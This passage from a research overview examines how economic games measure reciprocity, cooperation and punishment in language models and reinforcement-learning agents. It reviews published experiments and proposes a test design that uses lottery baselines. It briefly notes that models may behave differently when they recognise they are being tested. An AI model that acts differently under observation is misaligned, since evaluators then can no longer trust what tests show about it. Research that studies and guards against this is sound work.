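The models' steady cooperation doesn't rule out self-interest. Suppose the partner cooperates until the model defects, then defects forever. If the game has a 50 per cent chance of ending after each round, it lasts two rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an average total of 6. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, which also averages 6 in total. A selfish player who expects such a partner would therefore be willing to cooperate in every version that Pal and colleagues tested.

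A known last round is a stricter test because cooperating in it can't earn anything later. Five models played one another in games that the prompt said would last exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected only in the last round, and the other four models cooperated in every round of every game. Defecting in the last round earns more points whatever the partner does, so those four gave up points. But every partner had cooperated in all nine earlier rounds, so the experiment can't show whether the four models were reciprocating or would have cooperated with anyone.

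### One-shot games

A one-shot game shows what a model does when it has no earlier moves to respond to and no later rounds to consider. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in about a fifth of cases in the public goods game. Affonso cites a review of experiments in which people cooperated about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

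This finding suggests that the recent models have little unconditional generosity, at least in this setting. It doesn't show that they lack positive reciprocity, because the players chose simultaneously and no partner had yet done anything kind. A sequential prisoner's dilemma would test positive reciprocity.

The result makes cooperation in repeated games harder to interpret. When the same models played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, they earned an average of 1.77 points per round, where full cooperation would earn 2 and full defection 1. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, steady cooperation earns an expected 10 points and defection 7, so models that defect in one-shot games and cooperate in repeated ones are behaving as a selfish player would.

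The instructions may also have produced the defection. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and when Pal and colleagues added a similar sentence to their prompt, three of their five models switched to defecting almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in the one-shot games, but it cooperated in 32.2 per cent of last rounds in Affonso's study, whose prompts describe only the rules and the history. The difference between these results is not a valid measure of positive reciprocity, because the instructions and payoffs differed as well as the history.

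The reputation games, another part of the experiment, provide a better baseline. Each model met a new partner in every round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. Some partners had no history because they hadn't yet played. The chance of another round was always 80 per cent, so a model had as much reason to protect its reputation in the first round as in any later one.

The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time on partners who had just defected. This agrees with the split of Affonso's index, where withdrawal also explained nearly everything. The result doesn't directly measure positive reciprocity, though, because the partner had cooperated with someone else. By the time partners had histories, the models had also met some defectors, which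 may have made them less cooperative with everyone.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain how the models play these games. Self-interested players should cooperate more when another round is more likely, but in the reputation games the models cooperated less. In the version where models saw only their partner's own recent rounds, average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 points to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive and don't explain it.

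### Whether reasoning makes models less reciprocal

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer are more likely to free-ride. Tewolde and colleagues' own results suggest that reasoning isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B also defected in one-shot games, even though neither is a reasoning model in the form they tested.

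Affonso tested two models with reasoning switched on and off, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated.

| Model | Reasoning | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
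| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 |

Reasoning barely changed how often either model cooperated overall. The largest change was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became less willing to cooperate after a defection. These were repeated games, in which reasoning can lead a selfish player to cooperate, so the results don't contradict the finding that reasoning increases free-riding elsewhere. The results don't show a loss of positive reciprocity, but reasoning could hide such a loss by revealing the value of future cooperation.

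Differences between versions are much larger. The index is 48.9 for GPT-4o Mini, 57.3 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 7.7 for GPT-5 Mini. For Google's models, it rose from 6.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 83.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. A score therefore describes only the version tested, and the next version may behave very differently.

### Returns in the trust game

The trust game measures positive reciprocity more directly. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used it to study 20 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Grok 4.1, mainly to measure their expectations of others. The experimenters fed each model's answers back to it for up to 30 steps, and the answers usually settled within 20 steps. They treated the settled answers as the model's prior, its expectations before it has any evidence about its partner.

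For GPT-4.1, the experimenters compared several priors and found that the one they elicited from the model predicted its reciprocity better than the others did. A model that expects recipients to return a lot may therefore return a lot itself. This could be positive reciprocity, or the model could be reproducing what it has learned people usually do in a famous game. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to give the model the same money by lottery and see whether it still sent some to the other player.

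Other measures from trust games are less informative about reciprocity. Affonso's trust index measures how readily a model trusts its partner, not how it repays trust. It ranges from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B has a trust index of 0.59, slightly above the 0.57 average for Anthropic's models, although it is the only model in the study with a reciprocity index below zero.

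Tewolde and colleagues used a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time. The second player decides whether to share without knowing whether the first has invested, so sharing can't be a response to a kind act. If the first player invests, sharing leaves both with 10 points and keeping everything gives the second player 20. A model's choice to keep everything may reflect selfishness or a prediction that the first player won't invest.

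### What models write and what they do

People's descriptions of themselves often fail to predict how they behave in games. Many models output explanations of their moves, so researchers can make a similar comparison between the explanations and the moves.

Affonso counted how often certain words appeared in these explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 used "trust" 3.9 times per 1,000 words and Gemini 3 Pro used it 3.8 times, so a test based on that word would barely distinguish them. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none. The timing of such words distinguishes the models better than the total, because the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. "Fairness" also distinguished the two models, at 4.7 uses per 1,000 words against 1.4.

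Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to mark which of 15 kinds of reason appeared in each of the models' explanations. One was reciprocity, defined as responding in kind to what the other player had done. It appeared occasionally when the same partners played repeatedly, mostly in explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, and not at all in the reputation games. Self-interest was the most common reason overall.

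The models' written explanations suggest that they mostly returned cooperation because they expected to profit from it. But the prompt had told them to pursue their own points, so these explanations may only repeat the instruction. They also may not describe what produced the moves. A better test is whether behaviour changes when the stated reason no longer applies, as it did for the Gemini models in the last round.

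*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tests whether a poor opinion of someone affects how a model treats them. Each participant had 30 cents and could share any amount with a Person X, who was either "Bayesian" (willing to judge individuals partly by statistics about their group) or "egalitarian". The median amounts, in cents, were:

| | To the Bayesian person | To the egalitarian person |
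|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human medians exactly and gave the same answer every time in each condition. GPT-4o treated the two people almost alike. The paper calls the smaller transfers economic punishment, but they cost the giver nothing, since she keeps whatever she doesn't share, and Person X hasn't harmed her. The experiment therefore shows that opinions can affect a model's generosity, but it doesn't measure positive or negative reciprocity.

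### When punishment has a price

Few of these experiments let a model pay to harm its partner. Affonso's 38 games include the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. But his ultimatum results cover what models offer (40 to 50 per cent for Anthropic's models), and only rejecting an offer could show negative reciprocity in that game.

Of the studies covered here, Teo's working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closest to testing positive and negative reciprocity in the same models. Teo ran a public goods game with a punishment stage with the Qwen 2.5 family of models, copying the rules that Herrmann and colleagues had used with students. He also measured conditional cooperation by the strategy method, asking 20 times about each of 11 average contributions between 0 and 20 tokens.

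The larger models responded more strongly to what others gave. The slope was between 0.12 and 0.23 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), between 0.25 and 0.34 for one with 7 billion, and between 0.47 and 0.70 for one with 32 billion. Teo compares these slopes with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The largest model gives about as much extra for each token others give as Elena, whose slope was 0.6. As with Elena, the slope can't show positive reciprocity without a second schedule in which a lottery fixes the others' contributions.

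In the repeated game without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed level or rose on average. Teo concludes that the models don't update their expectations as the game goes on. That doesn't follow from the contributions alone, because players can update their expectations every round and still give more. Suppose each player expects the others to give what they gave on average in the previous round, and gives 6 tokens plus half of that amount. If all four start at 8 tokens, they give 10 in the next round, then 11, then 11.5, and approach 12.

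The punishment results give little sign of negative reciprocity. Teo describes the punishment option as inert, whereas it raised contributions in most of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. He also reports that the models punished contributors, which is antisocial punishment. A free rider who has just lost tokens might do this out of revenge, as some people seem to. To test this, an experimenter would have to check whether the models punish more after being punished and less when a lottery sets the contributions. Without those comparisons, the punishment of contributors could equally come from spite or from misunderstanding the rules.

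Even a clear result from Teo's experiment would not show whether the two traits are correlated, because each group consisted of copies of a single model with the same settings. The copies differ only through the randomness in how the model picks its words, so 96 of them are more like one person answering 96 times than like 96 people. Measuring a correlation requires agents that differ in other ways too, and the Qwen models in the study come in only six sizes.

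These models are also smaller than the leading ones. The newest models in Affonso's study, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were available by April 2026, and their scores may not hold for later versions. His index measures only whether models cooperate or withdraw, not whether they would pay to punish a partner who cheated them.

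## How to test each trait separately in artificial agents

An artificial agent that behaves like Ana, repaying favours and never retaliating, could earn the same score for cooperativeness as one that behaves like Ben, but the two would cause different problems. Other agents could cheat the first without being punished, while the second could start a feud over one accident.

*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Positive and negative reciprocity are propensities. For example, a model may be able to work out which punishment would deter a cheat but never punish anyone.

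The Foundation cites punitiveness as a propensity that can help cooperation in one setting and increase conflict in another. It also warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism. An agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma is easy to exploit, so companies would be unlikely to deploy it in most settings. A tester therefore needs to know how much an agent's kindness depends on the way others treat it.

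### Testing properties or testing situations

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues for testing such properties one at a time. She gives several reasons why cooperation in a simulated dilemma is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Simple games leave out too much, while complex scenarios make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models react to the wording of a game, and their training data probably covers the famous ones. Many models are still poor at pursuing goals, so they may cooperate out of incompetence. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

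Tilli instead proposes studying how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and measuring how strongly a given agent has it. Because each test covers a single property, a tester can use many tasks and check that the results agree.

Tilli's list of properties includes altruism, spite, exploitability and sanctioning others to enforce a norm. It omits positive and negative reciprocity, though she expects researchers to refine the entries and split some of them. She worries that a neglected or badly defined property could make earlier results obsolete, but is unsure how much the approach depends on exact definitions. Research on people supports this worry, because a minimum acceptable offer can reflect wounded pride or dislike of being behind as well as revenge. Tilli also thinks that current models' propensities come mainly from training for helpfulness and harmlessness, so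 these models are a poor guide to agents trained for other purposes. She would keep simulated scenarios to check whether the measured properties predict what agents do together.

The 2024 Concordia contest took the scenario approach. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote agents without knowing exactly which situations the agents would face. The agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages and played small games on a reality show. Copies of an agent formed the majority in some runs, while in others the agent joined a group of players with a different strategy. Each agent's score depended on how many players acted cooperatively, and the average was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

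This score measures the ability to find and secure mutual gains. Agents did worse in situations that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring them to discourage antisocial behaviour. A low score there could mean that an agent was unwilling to punish, punished the wrong player or failed to persuade a free rider to cooperate. Only two settings, the strike and the reality show, had that label, and both also required persuasion and calculation, so these demands are hard to separate using the contest's results.

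### A design with three histories

The following design is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The agent under test and its partner start with 20 points each. One of three things then happens:

- **Kind act.** The partner gives up 3 points so that the agent gains 9. The agent now has 29 and the partner 17.
- **Unkind act.** The partner gains 3 points by making the agent lose 9. The agent now has 11 and the partner 23.
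- **Chance.** A lottery produces one of these two results, and the partner makes no choice.

The kind and unkind acts involve the same amounts, which makes the two responses easier to compare. The lottery needs two versions because the acts lead to different payoffs. Having two versions also gives each trait its own baseline, so an error in one baseline can't create a false link between the traits.

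The agent then makes one decision. It can spend 2 points to give its partner 6 in half of the trials, or to make its partner lose 6 in the other half. It can always do nothing instead. Because it never meets the partner again, a purely selfish agent spends nothing.

The partner is scripted, like the ones in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) that always cooperated or always defected. To avoid deceiving the agent, a tester can use moves that earlier players made. Each trial should begin a new conversation so that earlier trials can't influence it.

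Each trait's score is again how often the agent pays to respond to the partner's act minus the baseline, which is how often it pays after the matching lottery.

Suppose two agents, Helix and Indigo, produce these results:

| Share of trials in which the agent paid to | Helix | Indigo |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after a kind act | 80% | 80% |
| Reward after the same gain by lottery | 20% | 80% |
| Punish after an unkind act | 10% | 70% |
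| Punish after the same loss by lottery | 10% | 10% |
| **Positive reciprocity** | 60 points | 0 points |
| **Negative reciprocity** | 0 points | 60 points |

Indigo and Helix each cooperate in 70 per cent of these trials, if rewarding and declining to punish both count as cooperation. They also reward kind partners equally often. But Indigo is just as generous to partners who have done nothing for it, and it retaliates against unkind ones. Helix repays kindness and doesn't retaliate.

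With 100 trials in each row, the margin of error on each score is at most about 11 points, provided the trials are independent. Some models always give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating it 100 times provides no more information than using it once. The tester should therefore vary the names, amounts and order of the options between trials.

Two other combinations are worth recording, although neither score includes them: rewarding unkind partners, which makes an agent easy to exploit, and punishing kind partners, which may mean the agent is spiteful or has misread the rules. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) similarly has separate entries for how much a player punishes, how selectively, in which direction, and how well it understands the rules.

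### Adding a future or an audience

To measure strategic behaviour, the tester repeats the trials but tells the agent that it will meet the same partner again. Suppose Helix now punishes 50 per cent of unkind partners and still punishes 10 per cent after a lottery. The difference is 40 percentage points, compared with zero in the one-shot version, so all 40 points depend on the prospect of another meeting. Helix has no measurable negative reciprocity, but partners who expect to meet it again still risk punishment if they cheat it.

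In a separate version, the tester tells the agent that future partners will see its choice but the current partner will never return. Any further change in its choice then reflects concern for reputation. A tester who added repetition and an audience together couldn't tell which one mattered.

An agent may also ignore the new information. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) found that models' choices did not differ significantly between interactions described as one-shot and those described as endlessly repeated. A strategic score of zero is therefore informative only if the agent can correctly say whether it will meet its partner again.

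### What could distort the scores

An agent that misreads the rules may reward or punish by mistake. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) presents a systematic way to check whether a model understands a game's rules and can read its history. In the design above, the tester could ask how many points each player would have after every possible choice. The dispute over confused human players suggests that a quiz alone isn't enough, so a few trials could offer an option that takes 2 points from the agent and changes nothing else. An agent that often chooses this option is careless or confused, even if it answers the quiz correctly.

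The repeated version introduces another source of error, because an agent may just repeat its previous move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separated this persistence from responses to the partner's last move. Every model tended to repeat its own moves. Four were more likely to cooperate after their partner cooperated, while Gemini 3.1 and Qwen were less likely to. A tester can separate persistence from responses to the partner by comparing rounds where the agent's previous move was the same but the partner's was different.

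A model may also recognise a famous game and reproduce the answer most common in its training data. Removing the game's name helps, but the structure may still be familiar. A better check is to vary how many points the agent must give up to punish an unkind partner. If the number rises from 2 to 10, an agent that weighs the loss should punish less often, while one that is repeating a memorised result may not change at all.

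Wording can matter even when the payoffs stay the same. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which puts social dilemmas into morally charged stories, builds on earlier evidence that context affects models' choices. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, the effect of larger payoffs on every model depended on the language of the prompt. Subtracting the lottery baseline removes a wording effect only if the effect is equally strong in both conditions. A tester could write 20 versions of each trial and calculate every agent's scores from ten of them, then from the other ten. If agents that score high on one set don't score high on the other, the differences between them come mostly from the wording.

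An agent that recognises the test is harder to deal with. Cox and Deck could hide people's choices from the experimenters, and positive reciprocity disappeared when they did. Researchers testing a model have to record its choices, so the best alternative is to build those choices into an ordinary task. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did this by letting an agent give up some of its own working capacity to help another agent with a backlog. The environment logged whether the agent gave up any capacity, so the researchers didn't need a judge to interpret what it wrote.

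That experiment measured giving rather than reciprocity, but a tester could adapt it by having some recipients help the agent first. Opus helped in 36 per cent of its sessions, while the other four models helped in 86 to 98 per cent. A model that helps almost everyone can't help noticeably more often after a favour, so the tester would have to make helping require a greater sacrifice. The partner's identity may matter too. Grok helped other copies of Grok in 50 per cent of sessions and other models in 97.5 per cent, though the copies also asked for help less often. The tester should therefore use the same kind of partner in the lottery and choice conditions.

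An instruction or persona can override an agent's default behavior. When Chan and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 model to act as a game theorist, it cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma and made fewer equal offers in the dictator game. Asking it to be wise, altruistic or tough but fair made no significant difference. A tester should run the trials without any stated goal, then again with the instructions the agent will have when deployed. If the scores differ, each applies only to the model under the instructions used in that run.

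### What counts as one agent

The contest entries show why the model alone may be the wrong thing to test. Smith and colleagues gave every team the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations and select the model's input. The agents still differed, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent.

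A company that wants to know how its agent will treat customers should test the complete deployed system, including its prompt, memory and tools. Changing any of these could change the scores, so the company would need to retest the system. Researchers who want to know whether the two traits are correlated across models need a sample in which each model counts once.

Estimating the correlation between the two scores requires many such models. If 20 independent models showed a correlation of zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.44 to 0.44. The estimates from the human games all fall within that range, and most are between zero and 0.2. Narrowing the interval to between −0.2 and 0.2 would take nearly 100 independent models. More trials per model would reduce the noise in each score but wouldn't increase the number of models in the sample.

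Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models from twelve families. If all 41 were independent, a correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.31. If all the models in a family behaved identically, there would be only twelve separate observations, and the margin would be about ±0.57. The correct margin lies somewhere between the two.

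If researchers give one model 100 different personas, a correlation across the personas would show which traits the model combines when it imitates people. For example, it might have learned from stories that loyal characters are also vengeful. The correlation wouldn't show whether models that repay kindness also punish when nobody has assigned them a character.

### Changing one trait to see whether the other moves

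Researchers can train a copy of a model to repay kindness and then check whether it also punishes more, which they can't do with a person. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) shows how to produce the training examples. The researchers wrote a formula for what an agent should value, calculated the choices that would maximise it in one game, and trained GPT-4o to make those choices.

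Researchers can use the formula that Bruhin and colleagues used to create training examples for the design above. Spending 2 points to give the partner 6 is worthwhile when the weight on the partner's payoff is above 0.25. If the weight is 0.1 after a lottery and rises by 0.3, to 0.4, after a kind act, the agent should reward kind partners and do nothing after a lottery. The researchers would train the model on many such cases and leave out every trial in which it could punish.

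The researchers would then compare the trained copy with the original in the punishment trials. If training increased the difference between punishing after unkind acts and punishing after lotteries, learning to repay kindness would also have made the model more vengeful. If the difference stayed the same, the traits would be at least partly separate in that model, provided that the copy also repaid kindness in situations it hadn't seen in training. A second copy, trained to reward everyone, would show whether any training on generous choices has the same effect. The researchers should also train a model to retaliate and test whether that changes how it repays kindness, because the effect might run in only one direction.

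*Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained to be prosocial with models trained to be antisocial. The antisocial models expected less reciprocity and sent less to people and to users of AI assistants, but not to a random device with the same record. This suggests that models can treat a lottery differently from a person, as the design requires. The antisocial models also read bad intentions into most harmless requests. Training a model in one trait might likewise change how it interprets other people's acts, and that change could cause a shift in punishment. To check this, the tester can ask each copy to rate how kind or unkind the partner's move was.

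Changing the prompt is easier than training the agent. A tester could add a sentence telling the agent to repay favours and see whether it also starts to punish. But the agent may treat that sentence as describing a character and infer the character's other traits from its training data, as it would with a persona.

### Agents with built-in preferences

Researchers also need to check a new test of reciprocity on agents whose preferences they already know. Reinforcement learning makes this possible because researchers specify the rewards used to train the agents.

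Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained some agents to earn points for themselves and others, called imitators, to match their partner's "niceness" as well. Niceness measures how much an agent's actions help or hurt the other player. Before adjusting its size, Eccles and colleagues calculated the imitator's extra reward as

−(own niceness − partner's niceness)²

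Suppose an imitator's niceness is 0. If its partner's niceness is either 2 or −2, the penalty is 4, which the imitator can reduce by being nicer in the first case and nastier in the second. Like Rabin's model, the formula links the two responses, so the positive and negative reciprocity scores should rise and fall together across imitators that differ only in the weight on this term.

A tester could break the link by using one weight when the partner is nicer than the agent and another when the partner is nastier. Setting either weight to zero would produce an artificial Ana or Ben, and a sound test should distinguish the two. But the training game would have to let agents punish their partners by giving up points of their own. In Coins, one of the games that Eccles and colleagues used, an agent gains 1 point by taking a coin of its partner's colour, and the partner loses 2. Retaliating this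 way raises the agent's own score, so it can't show negative reciprocity.

Agents that dislike inequality provide another check on the test. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) gave some agents a dislike of being ahead and others a dislike of being behind. Even a few agents that disliked being behind sustained cooperation by punishing defectors. If these agents care only about the payoffs, they should punish just as much when a lottery leaves them behind as when another agent does, so their score for negative reciprocity should be zero. A clearly positive score would suggest that the test does not separate inequality aversion from revenge.

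Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used a less direct method. During training, each agent received a random share of the other agents' rewards but had only uncertain information about its size, so it had to judge from a partner's behaviour whether to cooperate. Baker then tested the agents without the sharing or the uncertainty, so that only an agent's own points counted. Agents trained in the ordinary selfish way ended up always defecting, while Baker's agents cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner who always defected.

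Baker measured reciprocity as the number of defections against a partner who always defects, minus the number against one who always cooperates. Like Affonso's index for language models, this combines responses to good and bad treatment in one number. It also can't distinguish a habit of reciprocating from a strategy for earning more, because every test game lasted ten rounds. In a one-shot test, an agent can't earn more later by rewarding or punishing its partner, so doing either at the expense of its own payoff would be a habit left over from training.

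All these agents have learned only the games they were trained on. An agent that has never encountered a lottery may respond to one arbitrarily, so its training would have to include lotteries as well as both costly options.

### Whether game scores predict teamwork

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour in games predicts how well it works in a team. After playing six games, the same 41 models formed teams that shared a budget for analysing data and writing scientific reports, in 17,388 runs. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

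The table shows the predicted change in each score when a model is one standard deviation higher on a game measure, with the other measures held constant. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Measure from the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort limits everyone's payoff | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
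| Taking from the shared pool in team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043* |
| Taking from a shared resource when players can punish | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |

Models that took more from the shared pool in team production did worse on all three outcomes. The other measures predicted better results on some outcomes and worse results on others. For quality, the two large figures for taking from a shared resource nearly cancel out, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score only 0.13 higher. Kumar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to punishment matters more than how much a model takes. Another possibility is that each model behaves so similarly in the two versions that the analysis can't reliably separate their effects.

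Kumar and colleagues describe their results as predictive associations rather than proof of cause. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each game score has only 41 values, one per model. The equation they give controls for each model's size, benchmark scores and use of reasoning, but it has no term for other features that runs of the same model share.

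None of the six measures is a score for positive or negative reciprocity. In the version with punishment, a player can spend 1 token to remove 2 from a member of its own group, but the main measure is how much a model takes, not how much it spends on punishment. Researchers could add the two reciprocity scores and state their predictions in advance. For example, teams high in negative reciprocity might cope better with a member who keeps overspending the budget, but do worse after an accidental loss that looks deliberate. The games would add little time, since all six took a median of 1.5 minutes to run, compared with 10.4 minutes for one team project.

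### Producing tests in large numbers

A test that uses many different situations needs a way to produce them. In 2023, Chan and colleagues tried to do this at scale by having paid workers and a GPT-3 model write scenarios for several games. The model wrote 400 scenarios for each of three categories. Hired checkers accepted 74 per cent of its punishment scenarios, 34 per cent of its prisoner's dilemmas and 29 per cent of its dictator and ultimatum games.

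Even the accepted scenarios were unreliable. Chan and colleagues reviewed a sample of 20 prisoner's dilemmas and disagreed with the checkers on 85 per cent of them, compared with about 30 per cent for the other categories. The checkers had particular trouble judging whether each party had a reason to defect.

The scenarios don't measure negative reciprocity either. Chan and colleagues used the impunity version of the ultimatum game, in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects the offer, because they struggled to write convincing reasons why he would lose it. In the punishment game, a model chose a harsh, proportionate or lenient penalty for someone who had broken an agreement or harmed another person, but it could punish without giving anything up. Larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions chose proportionate penalties more often, which may reflect a view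 of justice rather than a willingness to make a sacrifice for revenge.

Newer models may write better scenarios, but a tester doesn't have to rely on them for correct payoffs. A program can set the points, the history and how much the agent gives up by choosing each option, leaving the model to write only the story around them. A second program can then check that every number appears correctly in the finished text. People would still need to read a sample to check that the acts sound kind or unkind as intended and that the lottery sounds like nobody's fault.
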